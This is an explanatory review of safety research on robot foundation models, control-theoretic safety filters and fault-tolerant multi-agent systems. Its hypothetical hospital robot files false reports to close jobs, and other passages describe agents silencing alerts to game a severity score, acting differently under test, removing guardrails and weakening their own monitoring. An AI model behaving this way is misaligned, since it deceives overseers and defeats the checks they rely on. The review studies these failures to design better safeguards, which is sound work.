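For decades, a robot that learned usually learned a single skill, such as climbing stairs or stitching a wound. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the launch paper of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit founded in mid-2026, dates the change to late 2023, when companies began spending billions of dollars on robot foundation models. One common recipe starts with a model that already handles images and text. Such a model reads and writes in small units called tokens, and developers make the least-used ones stand for robot movements. They then train the model on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, along with the camera images and instruction for each task. The finished model keeps some of its general knowledge, so an owner can tell the robot to tidy the kitchen without programming each step.

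Safety is harder to define for a generalist robot than for a factory robot, which is safe if it doesn't hit anyone who enters its workspace. *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots*, a workshop held in July 2026, gives the example of a robot that helps with a meal. Breaking an egg is unacceptable in the shop but necessary for an omelette, and moving a knife near somebody's hand may be too risky even if it never touches the hand. No fixed limit on speed or force would work for both cases.

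Researchers at Google DeepMind call this wider concern semantic safety, because it depends on what objects and situations mean. In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues used hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes to generate situations that a robot should avoid. They also had a model write "constitutions", which are lists of rules for a robot to consult before it acts, and amend the rules to handle finer distinctions. With the best of these constitutions, the model's verdicts matched human preferences 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules.

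Of the work described so far, this is the closest to alignment research, and it borrows its method from language models. But it mainly tests whether a model can recognise a bad action, and a rule against such actions helps only if the model applies it to its own conduct. The hospital robot's model might correctly answer that a robot should not report a nurse absent when the nurse is standing at the desk, then send that same report on the next slow delivery.

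Conference programmes have changed as well. In 2026, Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), a leading robotics conference, included a workshop called *Trustworthy Embodied Foundation Models*. The organisers asked for papers on jailbreaking, safety benchmarks, monitoring during operation, formal guarantees and recovery from failure. They named training objectives as one place to reduce risk but did not list alignment as a topic. At an ICRA workshop the same year, the engineer George Pappas spoke about jailbreaking attacks on robots that use language models, and one accepted paper dealt with hallucinations. Jailbreaking is a form of misuse and hallucination is a form of poor performance, so a roboticist could work on both without studying robots that have the wrong goal. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) also starts from robots that people trick into unsafe actions.

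The call for the first workshop on Safe Physical AI, which IJCAI scheduled for August 2026 in Bremen, lists "task specification, alignment, and intent understanding for physical agents" as a topic. It also lists the monitoring of untrusted models, which resembles the proposal by Shah and colleagues to treat an AI system as an untrusted insider. However, IJCAI is a general AI conference, so the workshop is weaker evidence about robotics than one at RSS would be. The workshop was also small, with room in the preliminary timetable for 16 short papers, about half the number now posted under arXiv's robotics label on an average day.

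The Physical AI Safety Institute announced a second such workshop for 12 November in Austin, Texas, during the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL). It invited papers on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), alignment and control for robot foundation models. The event does not seem to have been part of the official workshop programme. CoRL's *Call for Workshops* (2026) scheduled all official workshops for 9 November, and a list of 18 workshop titles CoRL had published by August does not include it.

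None of those 18 titles mentions safety, although CoRL had hosted the second edition of a workshop on safe and robust robot learning a year earlier. Sessions on surgery or autonomous driving may have covered safety anyway. Still, an event that an outside nonprofit holds during a conference is weaker evidence about the field than one that the conference's own organisers selected. The accepted papers would show how many roboticists answered the Institute's call, but no list of them could be found in early December.

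### Does almost nobody work on the safety of these models?

Haon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, the call for papers for the Austin workshop, wrote that robot foundation models were close to widespread deployment and that "almost nobody is working on their safety". The same message advertised the Physical AI Safety Institute's fellowship. The Institute also asks the public for donations, and it started with a grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. People who are recruiting and raising money to work on a problem have a reason to call it neglected. The claim may still be true, but it should be checked against other evidence.

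*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to be strong evidence against the claim. It reviews more than 500 papers on the safety of AI systems that act in the physical world. It groups them by the part of the system at risk, from perception and reasoning to planning, action, and agents with memory and tools, and describes attacks and defences for each part.

The 500 papers cover much more than robot foundation models, though. Li and colleagues say they included work on vision, language and multimodal models wherever it seemed relevant to physical systems. For example, they list 29 adversarial attacks on visual perception, dating back to 2017, and nearly all of them target components that do one job, such as the detectors and trackers in a self-driving car. Only one targets a general-purpose image encoder of the kind that modern vision-language models build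 on, and none targets a complete robot foundation model. The number of papers about the safety of robot foundation models must therefore be well below 500.

Misalignment has an even smaller place in the survey. Li and colleagues summarise the field in a table of 13 threats, most of which involve an adversary who doctors an image, plants a trigger in the training data or corrupts the robot's memory. The closest to misalignment is "cascading failure", which includes agents that erode their own alignment by modifying themselves. The table has no row for cases where the user is honest but the robot has learned the wrong goal. Li and colleagues set out to cover safety research in general, but they chose to organise it around attacks, which leaves less room for harms without an attacker, so the survey may miss some relevant work.

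The Institute's launch paper is more careful than its call for papers. It acknowledges decades of rich literature on safe robots, most of it about machines with narrow tasks and a clear definition of safety. It also mentions a few recent papers that apply interpretability or jailbreaking methods to robot foundation models, and early attempts to extend older robot safety techniques to open-ended tasks. It objects that papers on making the models more capable vastly outnumber these efforts.

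The Institute's funding claims need similar care. It says that investment in these models exceeds $18.7 billion and that dedicated funding for their safety, to its knowledge, "rounds to zero". By its breakdown, companies that focus on the models raised about $7.9 billion, and the remaining $10.8 billion went to makers of humanoid robots, who presumably spend part of it on motors and factories. Safety spending also cannot be quite zero, because one of the workshop's invited speakers leads robot safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The Institute may have meant grants and other outside funding, where a figure near zero is more plausible.

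The narrower claim that few people study whether robot foundation models might competently pursue the wrong goal is better supported, though nobody has counted the researchers. Alt and colleagues write that most current work on the vulnerabilities of intelligent robots concerns either a lack of robustness or deliberate misuse, and they call the community around physical AI safety "small but growing". They were launching a laboratory and looking for collaborators, so they have much the same incentive as the Institute. Li and colleagues' table also supports the claim, and it is better evidence because they had no such laboratory to promote.

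Those few researchers still rely largely on conjecture. Alt and colleagues suggest that a robot with access to its own hardware could remove a guardrail, or alter its body in a way that gets it reward it hasn't earned. They also expect advanced models to notice when they are being tested in simulation, because language models already show signs of recognising tests. If they are right, the hospital robot might wait for every lift in a simulated ward and go back to dropping deliveries in the real one. Testing on real robots would help, but it is slow and expensive, and some dangerous situations would be unethical to stage.

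The shortage of such research matters more if safety work on language models doesn't carry over to robots, and the Institute gives several reasons to doubt that it does. It cites an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which the language model Claude steered a robot and, on request, photographed confidential material and passed it to the user, although the same model refuses to reveal such secrets in text. The guardrail seems to have applied more to text conversations than to the act of revealing a secret. Some newer robot models also leave movement to a separate component, an "action expert", and many interpretability methods designed for language models may not work on some of these components. The Institute also expects that one such method, the sparse autoencoder, may have limited success on robot models because open robot datasets are fairly small and narrow.

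There is also evidence that some methods will carry over. In a paper presented at CoRL in 2025, the Institute's founders studied the internals of robot foundation models and found that concepts from the original vision-language model survived training on robot data. These concepts were associated with reasoning about behaviour as well as about the instruction. This suggests that researchers could use some existing tools to look for a wrong goal inside a robot's planner. The Institute accepts that such transfer is possible and argues that too few people have tried it.

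### Roboticists and AI safety researchers

The two workshops that name alignment also give a rough idea of who is involved. The Bremen workshop listed 27 people: six organisers, four speakers and a programme committee of 17. Nine have robots in their job description or listed speciality, and three more work in nearby branches of engineering such as the verification of autonomous systems. Only one, Justin Shenk of Redwood Research, came from an organisation devoted to AI safety. The other 14 are mainly in machine learning, law and ethics. These labels are loose, as Alex Robey, for example, belongs to a machine-learning department but publishes on robots.

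Of the four speakers announced for Austin, Marco Pavone of Stanford and Nvidia and Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon work on robots. Bajcsy was also on the Bremen list. Thomas Fel works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Vikas Sindhwani leads the Google DeepMind work on robot safety and alignment.

So roboticists outnumber AI safety specialists on both lists, which counts against the idea that outsiders simply brought the subject into robotics. The lists are weaker evidence of what these people study, since a committee member may have agreed to review papers on collision avoidance and have no interest in misaligned goals. Alt's involvement plainly goes further. Alt, a technical director at a Bremen institute, had already co-founded a company for safe robot intelligence before helping to organise the August workshop, and then launched Convergent Robotics to test advanced robot models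 for dangerous behaviour.

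## What does control theory mean by safety, and how much of misalignment does it cover?

Control theorists define a system as safe if it never leaves a chosen set of states. A guarantee that the system will stay in that set can hold even when an AI planner has the wrong goal, because it limits what the planner can do. But someone has to choose the set, and the guarantee doesn't cover harms they didn't consider. Even so, since 2024 a few researchers have argued that control theory should play a much larger part in alignment, and control conferences have begun to schedule talks on AI safety.

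### Staying inside a set

The term "safety" comes from computer science. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 to reason about whether programs are correct. Safety means that bad things don't happen, and its counterpart, liveness, means that good things eventually do. For a lift, safety means that the doors never open onto an empty shaft, and liveness means that the lift eventually arrives after somebody presses the button. According to the paper, control theory had focused far more on its own version of liveness, called stability, which means making a system settle at the speed, temperature or position its designers want.

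An engineer describes the system's state, x, as a list of numbers, such as a robot's position and speed, and picks a function h that turns any state into a single number. The safe set contains every state where h(x) ≥ 0, with h(x) = 0 at its edge. The system is safe if it always stays in this set after starting there.

A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s gives the minimum requirement: h must not be falling when the system is at the edge. A controller that applied this rule only at the edge would get no warning, though. A control barrier function extends the requirement to the whole safe set, and its simplest form is

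dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The margin h may shrink no faster than γ times its current value. The general version replaces γh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action satisfies the condition. Any reasonably smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set.

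Engineers can turn this condition into a safety filter. The planner proposes an action, and the filter looks for the closest action that satisfies the condition. If the proposal already satisfies it, it goes through unchanged. Ames and colleagues list applications in cars, drones, teams of robots, and walking robots crossing stepping stones. The definition of safety has changed little, and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) still starts from the set where h(x) ≥ 0.

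### A safe robot with the wrong drug

Suppose a hospital robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a patient, who is standing still 2 m away. If d is the distance between them, h = d − 0.5, which is 1.5 at the start. When the robot approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at the same speed, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes v ≤ γh, and with γ = 1 per second the robot may initially approach at up to 1.5 m/s. The filter would reduce a planner command of 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s and leave a command of 1 m/s unchanged.

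| Distance from patient | h | Approach speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 | up to 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | up to 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | up to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | none |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 | must back away at 0.1 m/s or more |

A robot that always drove at the limit would be 1.05 m from the patient after one second and 0.57 m after three, and would never reach half a metre. If the patient walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the limit at two metres falls to 1 m/s, because the two speeds add up. A larger γ makes the robot brake later. With γ = 2, it could approach a stationary patient at 3 m/s from two metres away. In the last row, the robot has got too close, perhaps after a sensor error, and must back away. Ames and colleagues stress the practical benefit of this recovery, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set. The example assumes that the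 robot can change speed instantly, so a heavy robot with weak brakes would need an h that also depends on its speed.

The limit applies whatever the planner's reason for speeding, so the filter does protect people from some misaligned behaviour.

Now suppose the robot is carrying the wrong drug. The distance is still 2 m and h is still 1.5, so the filter lets the robot deliver the drug at a safe speed. The filter has worked as designed, but h doesn't depend on what is in the box, so it is the same whether the drug is right or wrong. The hospital could have the robot compare the barcode on the box with the patient's wristband before the box opens. That would deal with this mistake, but the hospital would have to anticipate other mistakes too.

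When the robot falsely reports nurses absent so that it can drop slow deliveries, the failure is one of liveness, in Lamport's terms, because the good thing, the delivery, never happens. A robot that never moved would still satisfy the barrier condition. Control theory has tools for liveness, called Lyapunov functions, and engineers can combine them with barrier functions in one controller. But a Lyapunov function leads the system to a target that the engineer has specified, and if that target is "all jobs closed", a false report gets the robot there sooner.

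### AI safety at control conferences

AI safety now has a place, though usually a small one, at the field's main meetings. George Pappas, who spoke about jailbreaking attacks on robots at ICRA, also gave one of the five plenary talks at the American Control Conference in July 2025. The abstract of *Control for A.I. Safety* (Pappas, 2025) lists large error rates, lack of robustness, hallucinations and jailbreaking as the reasons for concern, but does not mention misalignment. The proposed remedy is safety filters, built with barrier functions and related tools, for robots and other physical systems that rely on deep learning.

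Another plenary on the American Control Conference's list covered ways to steer a language model while it generates text, and gave alignment as one application. This is closer to misalignment, but the aim was to match user feedback, and a model may do that because it has learned to please people rather than to help them.

According to IEEE CDC's *Workshops* page, one of the 12 full-day workshops at the December 2025 Conference on Decision and Control (CDC) was on language models and control. Its programme included a talk by Jaime Fisac called "AI Safety Filters: the Control Theory of Safe Intelligence" and one by Pappas on guardrails for robots that use language models. Other talks covered subjects such as models of the genome and the mathematics of attention, a central mechanism in language models. Two of the other workshops, one on invariance and one on provable guarantees for autonomous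 systems, seem from their titles to have been about safety in the field's traditional sense.

*Safety as a System Property*, a workshop scheduled for the IFAC World Congress in Busan, South Korea, in August 2026, took a wider view. Its premise was that perception, learning, planning and control now depend on each other so closely that engineers can't establish safety by analysing each component alone. This applies to the hospital robot, whose false reports look normal to most of the teams that built it. But the talk titles in the advance programme concern changing data, uncertainty and formal verification. None refers to a system that has learned the wrong goal, although a speaker may have discussed one.

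These events are still a change from *Control for Societal-scale Challenges*, the IEEE Control Systems Society's 2023 road map, edited by Annaswamy, Johansson and Pappas. About 120 people contributed to the road map, which sets out where the field could make a difference over the next decade, from climate change and health care to the teaching of control. Its ethics chapter has sections on the ethics of autonomous systems, ethics and fairness, regulatory issues, and how these subjects intersect with control. Misalignment does not appear in these headings or in those of the sections on AI and safety-critical systems. According to its description, Brunton's companion video, *Ethics, Fairness, and Regulatory Issues*, covers the issues that arise when people apply control to major societal challenges, which suggests an emphasis on how people use the technology.

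Headings are weak evidence, because a section on the ethics of autonomous systems could easily discuss a machine with the wrong goal. At least one contributor, Anca Dragan, knew the problem well. She had co-written a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot must work out what a person wants. The road map also came out soon after ChatGPT's release, before most engineers had seen a language model operate a robot.

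The same few people keep appearing. Pappas co-edited the road map, gave the plenary and organised the CDC workshop with Carmen Amo Alonso and Paulo Tabuada, who has also co-authored work with Ames. Prominent members of the field are clearly interested, but the programmes don't show how far the interest has spread.

### Alignment as a control problem

The most developed proposal comes from Fisac and the roboticist Andrea Bajcsy. In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), they object that most safety work on generative AI adjusts a model's outputs to match human examples or feedback, even though the consequences also depend on what the user does next. In their example, a child home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot suggests microwaving the kernels in a bowl. The advice sounds harmless until the child picks a metal bowl. A control engineer would recognise the problem from driving.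 A car that speeds up towards a traffic jam hasn't hit anything yet, but soon braking will no longer prevent a crash.

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish people's values from their needs. Values go into an AI system's objective, which it should try to achieve as well as it can. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are constraints that it must never violate. Safety then means that the person's critical needs are met at all times.

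Their proposed filter has a fallback policy, whose only purpose is to avoid catastrophe, and a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the AI's proposed action. If it would, the action goes through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a safer one, such as telling the child to use a microwave-safe bowl. The designers determine which situations are safe by setting up a game between the AI and an imaginary user. The AI tries to keep the smallest future safety margin as large as possible, while the user does the most harmful thing the designers' assumptions allow. If the AI can keep the margin from going negative, the situation is safe.

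They prove that such a filter keeps the system out of failure, as the AI's internal state represents it, under any task policy. The proof requires a safe starting point, accurate predictions from the monitor, and a user who behaves within the assumed limits. The best argument for the approach is that it also covers misaligned policies, so nobody has to find out what the AI is trying to do.

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues more broadly that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalise, and that it lacks a shared account of where in a system each safeguard operates. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to law and society, and wants researchers to use control theory to work out how safeguards at different layers interact. Badly chosen training data, for example, could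 undermine even a sophisticated filter on a model's outputs.

Perrier gives a toy example in which training changes a model's parameters step by step, with some random noise, and a single score measures the model's behaviour. The controller can't measure the parameters directly, so it estimates them from the score and then corrects them. Perrier says standard methods give the best possible combination of estimate and correction, but this depends on strong assumptions. The score must be a weighted sum of the parameters, with known weights, and the designers must already know which score they want.

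*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes rebuilding control theory for AI rather than transferring it as it stands. Control engineers define terms such as stability and robustness in general and then apply them to particular machines, whereas methods for checking AI systems tend to be specific to one model or application. The paper proposes general definitions for AI too, under the name "data control". It defines AI safety partly as ensuring that systems "function as intended", which would cover misalignment. But it emphasises that AI often fails when its input data differ from its training data. Such failures can be ordinary mistakes or misaligned behaviour, and the paper's definition doesn't distinguish between them.

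### What is the state of a conversation?

A filter needs a state. For the robot near the patient, the state is a distance in metres, but a conversation has no obvious equivalent. Bajcsy and Fisac use the AI's internal state, the numbers in which a language model encodes the conversation so far. Perrier's toy model uses the parameters during training, and other layers of the stack have their own states. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats language models as dynamical systems and takes two standard questions from control theory: whether suitable inputs can steer the internal state, and whether that state can be inferred from the outputs.

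Having several candidates isn't a serious problem, because engineers also describe the same aircraft in different coordinates for different purposes. Interpreting the numbers is harder. If d falls from 2 to 1, the robot is a metre closer to the patient, but nobody can usually say whether the same change in a number inside a language model means the child is any closer to the microwave. The designers would have to train another model to estimate the safety margin, and that model could be wrong.

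A further drawback of Bajcsy and Fisac's choice is that their guarantee only keeps the system out of states in which the AI's own representation indicates a possible failure. If the AI represents a metal bowl as glass, the guarantee can formally hold while the child microwaves the bowl. The same could happen with a misaligned system. The filter might still work if the model has learned a bad goal but represents the ward accurately. But if training has also led the hospital robot's model to represent every slow delivery as an absent nurse, the filter will not detect the problem.

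Perrier's toy model has a similar limitation. Many different sets of parameters produce the same score, so the controller can't distinguish them. In the same way, two robots could close the same share of jobs, one by delivering antibiotics and the other by sending false reports. With noise in every parameter, the controller's uncertainty about the differences between parameter sets would keep growing, and the steady estimate that Perrier describes would not exist. The obvious remedy is to measure more than one thing, and Perrier sees research on AI models' internals as a way to build better models of the system.

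Ullrich and colleagues largely concede the difficulty. They say that control theory developed around explicit equations, while a neural network contains its rules only implicitly, so the existing theory doesn't transfer directly. They propose sorting AI systems by how they behave over time, then defining properties such as stability for each type. That order seems sensible, but it doesn't yet define the state of a conversation.

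### Who decides what goes into h?

Even with an agreed state, someone has to decide which states are unacceptable. Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways of doing this:

- Designers can write rules for everyone.
- The AI can draw on common sense that it learned from its training data.
- A user can state a personal need, such as avoiding an allergen.
- The AI can infer a need that the user hasn't mentioned, such as avoiding a distressing topic.

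A rule or common sense might have stopped the robot with the wrong drug. Bajcsy and Fisac tried to show that models may have enough common sense by giving GPT-4 the popcorn conversation and asking whether the user could have come to harm. GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. Bajcsy and Fisac call this evidence anecdotal, and their question also hinted that something was wrong. A filter would have to detect the danger without a hint, before the chatbot replied. Even with the best of Google DeepMind's robot constitutions, a model's judgments differed from human preferences about one time in six, which would be far too often for a filter against serious harm.

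Distinguishing needs from values makes the task smaller, because designers only have to write down what must never happen, not everything people care about. People probably agree more readily about burns and bankruptcy than about what makes a good life. This is a strong reply, but it works better for sudden disasters than for slow neglect. Repeatedly delivering antibiotics late to the top floor might kill somebody even though one late box may do no harm, and it is hard to say which delivery made the delays dangerous.

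Perrier considers a related objection, Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier replies that every method that optimises something has this problem, and that control theory has techniques for planning against the worst case, including attempts to game the objective. The first point is fair, but these techniques help only with possibilities that the designers have described. An engineer who never imagined a false "recipient unavailable" report would leave it out of the worst case too.

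People may also disagree about what h should contain. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that control engineers already make such choices for society, mostly by following industry conventions. For example, when a power grid can't take all the electricity from people's solar panels, the operator can waste as little as possible, cut everyone by the same amount, or follow a rule that never shuts out any household completely. Each rule is fair in some sense but favours different households.

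Hall and colleagues propose using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to make these decisions explicit. The theory can also expose bad rules that look reasonable. Suppose one option places burdens of 1 and 2 units on two people, and another places 3 units on each. The second option scores better on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, because the burdens are equal, although both people are worse off. Such methods could help a hospital decide openly how to share its robots among wards. However, they start from the known burdens on each person, so they can't identify a harm that nobody has noticed.

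### Predicting what people will do

The filter also has to predict the consequences of an action. For the robot near the patient, this takes a little physics, and engineers know how to allow for errors. If the distance sensor may overstate d by up to 0.2 m, they can use h = d − 0.7, which lowers the speed limit to 1.3 m/s at a measured distance of two metres. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* develops barrier functions for systems whose exact state is unknown, and *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) for systems whose equations are uncertain. Perrier replies to critics that control theory has long dealt with uncertainty, and that even an approximate model can give useful bounds.

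These methods work well when engineers can say how wrong their model might be. A sensor's data sheet may give its maximum error, but there is no equivalent for what a child might do after reading a sentence. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore design the filter to account for every response within limits the designers set. If the limits are wide, almost any advice could end badly and the chatbot becomes useless. If they are narrow, the child may do something outside them, and the guarantee no longer applies. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that language models will help by simulating realistic users, but they accept that for the foreseeable future the assurance will probably be statistical, which leaves room for rare but catastrophic failures.

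Another option is to hand control to a simpler, conventional system whenever the AI crosses a safety threshold. Ullrich and colleagues say that this transfers to more kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do. A hospital might accept that limit for a robot, which can stop and call a nurse. It would be harder to find a conventional substitute for a chatbot halfway through a conversation.

Bajcsy and Fisac also expect safety assurances to improve as AI models do, since a better model would predict people's behaviour more accurately. That is plausible when the model's failures are mistakes, but a misaligned model might use the same ability to find harmful actions that the filter doesn't recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac say their approach could help against misalignment, as long as nobody can remove or alter the filter without authorisation. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents weakened their own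 safety monitoring, so engineers would have to protect the filter from the AI too. For a robot, that could mean running the filter on a separate computer that the planner has no permission to change.

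## Do networking and distributed-systems researchers treat AI agents as a safety problem?

Many networking and distributed-systems researchers do, but they usually worry about agents that make mistakes or are compromised by attackers. Distributed-systems engineers have spent decades building dependable services from parts that may fail, and some now apply the same methods to AI agents that run clouds and networks. Several of these methods would also restrain a misaligned agent. Redundancy is a weaker defence against misalignment, because copies of one model share whatever goal it has learned.

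### Crashes, lies and spare machines

An online service can survive a broken machine if other machines, called replicas, hold the same data and process the same requests. The number of replicas the service needs depends on how they fail. A replica with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while one with a Byzantine fault behaves arbitrarily and may report a job as open to one machine and as closed to another. The name "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Its lead author, Leslie Lamport, had also introduced the term "safety".

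According to lecture notes for the University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems*, a voting service needs 2f + 1 replicas to survive f crashes, which leaves a majority of f + 1. Surviving f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why. (They also built a file system with this protection that ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one.)

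If one replica may be faulty (f = 1) and there are only three, the service can't wait for all three to answer, because the faulty one may have gone silent. It has to act on two answers. But the silent replica may just be slow, and one of the two answers may be false, in which case the service can't tell which one is true. With a fourth replica, the service can act on three answers, at least two of which are true. In general, a service with n replicas has to act on n − f answers, up to f of which may be false. The true answers outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f.

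All of this assumes that replicas fail independently, which the Utah notes call the "key restriction". Castro and Liskov recommend that each replica run different code on a different operating system, with its own root password and administrator. Otherwise an attacker who gets into one replica could get into the rest the same way. Even separately written programs can fail together. A blog post about Castro and Liskov's paper, also called *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), warns that many developers make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

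### Four copies of one model

Suppose the hospital checks every "recipient unavailable" report before it closes a delivery. It runs four copies of a checking program, enough to tolerate one fault, and each copy gives the wrong verdict on 1% of reports. If the errors are independent, all four copies are right 96.06% of the time (0.99⁴), and exactly one is wrong 3.88% of the time (4 × 0.01 × 0.99³). Two or more are wrong on the remaining 0.06% or so, about one report in 1,700.

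If all four copies run the same AI model and err on the same reports, the chance that two or more are wrong rises 17-fold, to 1%. That is no better than with a single copy, and adding more copies doesn't lower it.

| Copies | Faults tolerated | Too many wrong, if errors are independent | Too many wrong, if all err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06% | 1% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.003% | 1% |
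| 10 | 3 | 0.0002% | 1% |

A shared misaligned goal could be worse than the last column suggests, because 1% is an average over all reports. If the model has learned to approve any report that ends a long wait for the lift, every copy will approve every false report of that kind, and an engineer would normally take the unanimous vote as a good sign.

The obvious remedy is to use different models, which helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more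 errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages can't be used directly in the replica example because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They also concern exam answers, and two models could make the same mistakes in chemistry while having different goals. Nobody in this line of work seems to have measured how often separately trained models learn the same wrong goal. There is some reason to expect it, because if the hospital trained four different models with the same reward for closed jobs, all four could exploit the same loophole.

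Castro and Liskov's method also requires replicas to be deterministic, meaning that the same request always produces the same result. Replicas running different code can easily meet this requirement when they compute a bank balance, because there is only one right answer. But two good planners may send a robot along different corridors for equally good reasons, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean that either is faulty.

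### Language-model agents as unreliable nodes

Some researchers have begun to treat a group of language-model agents as a distributed system. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) rejects the assumption that agents from the same model family fail independently, because a bias in the training data or a weakness in the prompt could make them fail in the same way. It proposes estimating how strongly each pair's failures are correlated and then choosing a varied panel of agents. This would help with a shared bias that shows up in the test cases used for the estimate, but not with a wrong goal that only affects behaviour in situations those cases leave out.

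*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats a model's errors as crash faults, on the grounds that they are incorrect but not adversarial, and therefore uses majority voting among 2f + 1 agents. The voting works if one trusted program counts the votes, since f + 1 right answers outnumber f wrong ones. But it is odd to call an error a crash, because a crashed replica sends nothing, while the hospital robot sends a well-formed report that is false.

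*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) shows how easily definitions of Byzantine agents can leave out misalignment. The paper divides these agents into adversarial ones and faulty ones, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. It attributes Byzantine behaviour to systematic errors, such as hallucinations, or to adversarial manipulation. A misaligned agent fits neither explanation well, because it is competent and nobody has manipulated it. Engineers could still count it as adversarial, and a defence that works against a deliberate attacker might also work against it, as long as most other agents don't share its goal.

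Experiments on such groups have given very different results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents exchanged messages to try to agree on a number, and a single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Most failures were failures of liveness, in which the group never settled on a number, rather than cases where it settled on a bad one. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), by contrast, reports that agents solving school mathematics problems often tolerated more faulty agents than the classical limit, which is fewer than a third, and reached consensus even when about 86% of them were malicious.

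The tasks probably explain much of the difference. An agent can check a mathematical answer and ignore a malicious majority, but it can't check which arbitrary number a group should pick. The second result also doesn't refute the 3f + 1 rule, which is a worst-case guarantee that doesn't depend on what the messages mean. Neither experiment provides much evidence about misalignment. *Can AI Agents Agree?* deliberately gave its agents no preference about the outcome, whereas a misaligned agent is dangerous because it has one.

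### Agents that repair clouds

Some of the most developed work on agents in distributed systems aims to automate the job of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents by running a small application, such as a hotel-booking service, and deliberately breaking part of it. The agent then has to notice the fault, find the component responsible, work out the cause or repair the damage. All its requests to the cloud go through an interface that validates them, which the team describes as a safeguard against unintended disruption. The threat considered here is error, and a repair that causes a new fault elsewhere counts against the agent, whatever led to it.

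STRATUS, from an overlapping team, goes further and offers a guarantee. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, divide the work among four agents, which detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo repairs that go wrong. They measure how bad a state s of the system is with a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity.

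Before a repair, the system records its current state. The repair agent then runs a limited number of commands (at most 20 in the team's version). If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one of the team's examples, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a bad software update raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the update and severity returns to 15. Every completed repair therefore leaves severity the same or lower, a property the team calls transactional no-regression.

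The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, each repair has a limited length, and undoing restores the old state exactly. The team concedes that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, for example when a command has effects outside the system. With GPT-4o, STRATUS still solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, compared with three when it could retry without undoing its failed attempts and two when it had a single attempt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now, though the proof doesn't depend on the model.

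The paper lists the dangers as imperfect understanding, flawed plans and hallucinations, all of which are errors. The no-regression rule would still limit some misaligned agents, because the undo step doesn't depend on why severity rose. But an agent could lower the severity score without fixing the system. If a system has ten alerts, three broken commitments and two unhealthy machines, and every weight is 1, its severity is 15. An agent that switches off six of the alerts lowers severity to 9, which is an improvement under the rule. STRATUS has other checks that might catch this, such as restrictions on commands and tests of whether users' requests succeed. Still, OpenAI's agents did weaken their own monitoring, so the possibility isn't far-fetched.

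The STRATUS experiments show a hint of the same problem. In eight problems from ITBench, another benchmark, the injected fault disappeared when the failing component restarted, because the fault injector no longer recognised the component. STRATUS tended to restart components one by one, and so it passed. The team warns that this may not work on real faults that persist. A flaw in the benchmark explains this behaviour better than reward hacking does, since restarting is a sensible first response to a failure and the team used off-the-shelf models that it had not trained on these tests. However, an agent trained for long enough to pass that benchmark might learn to restart components instead of repairing them.

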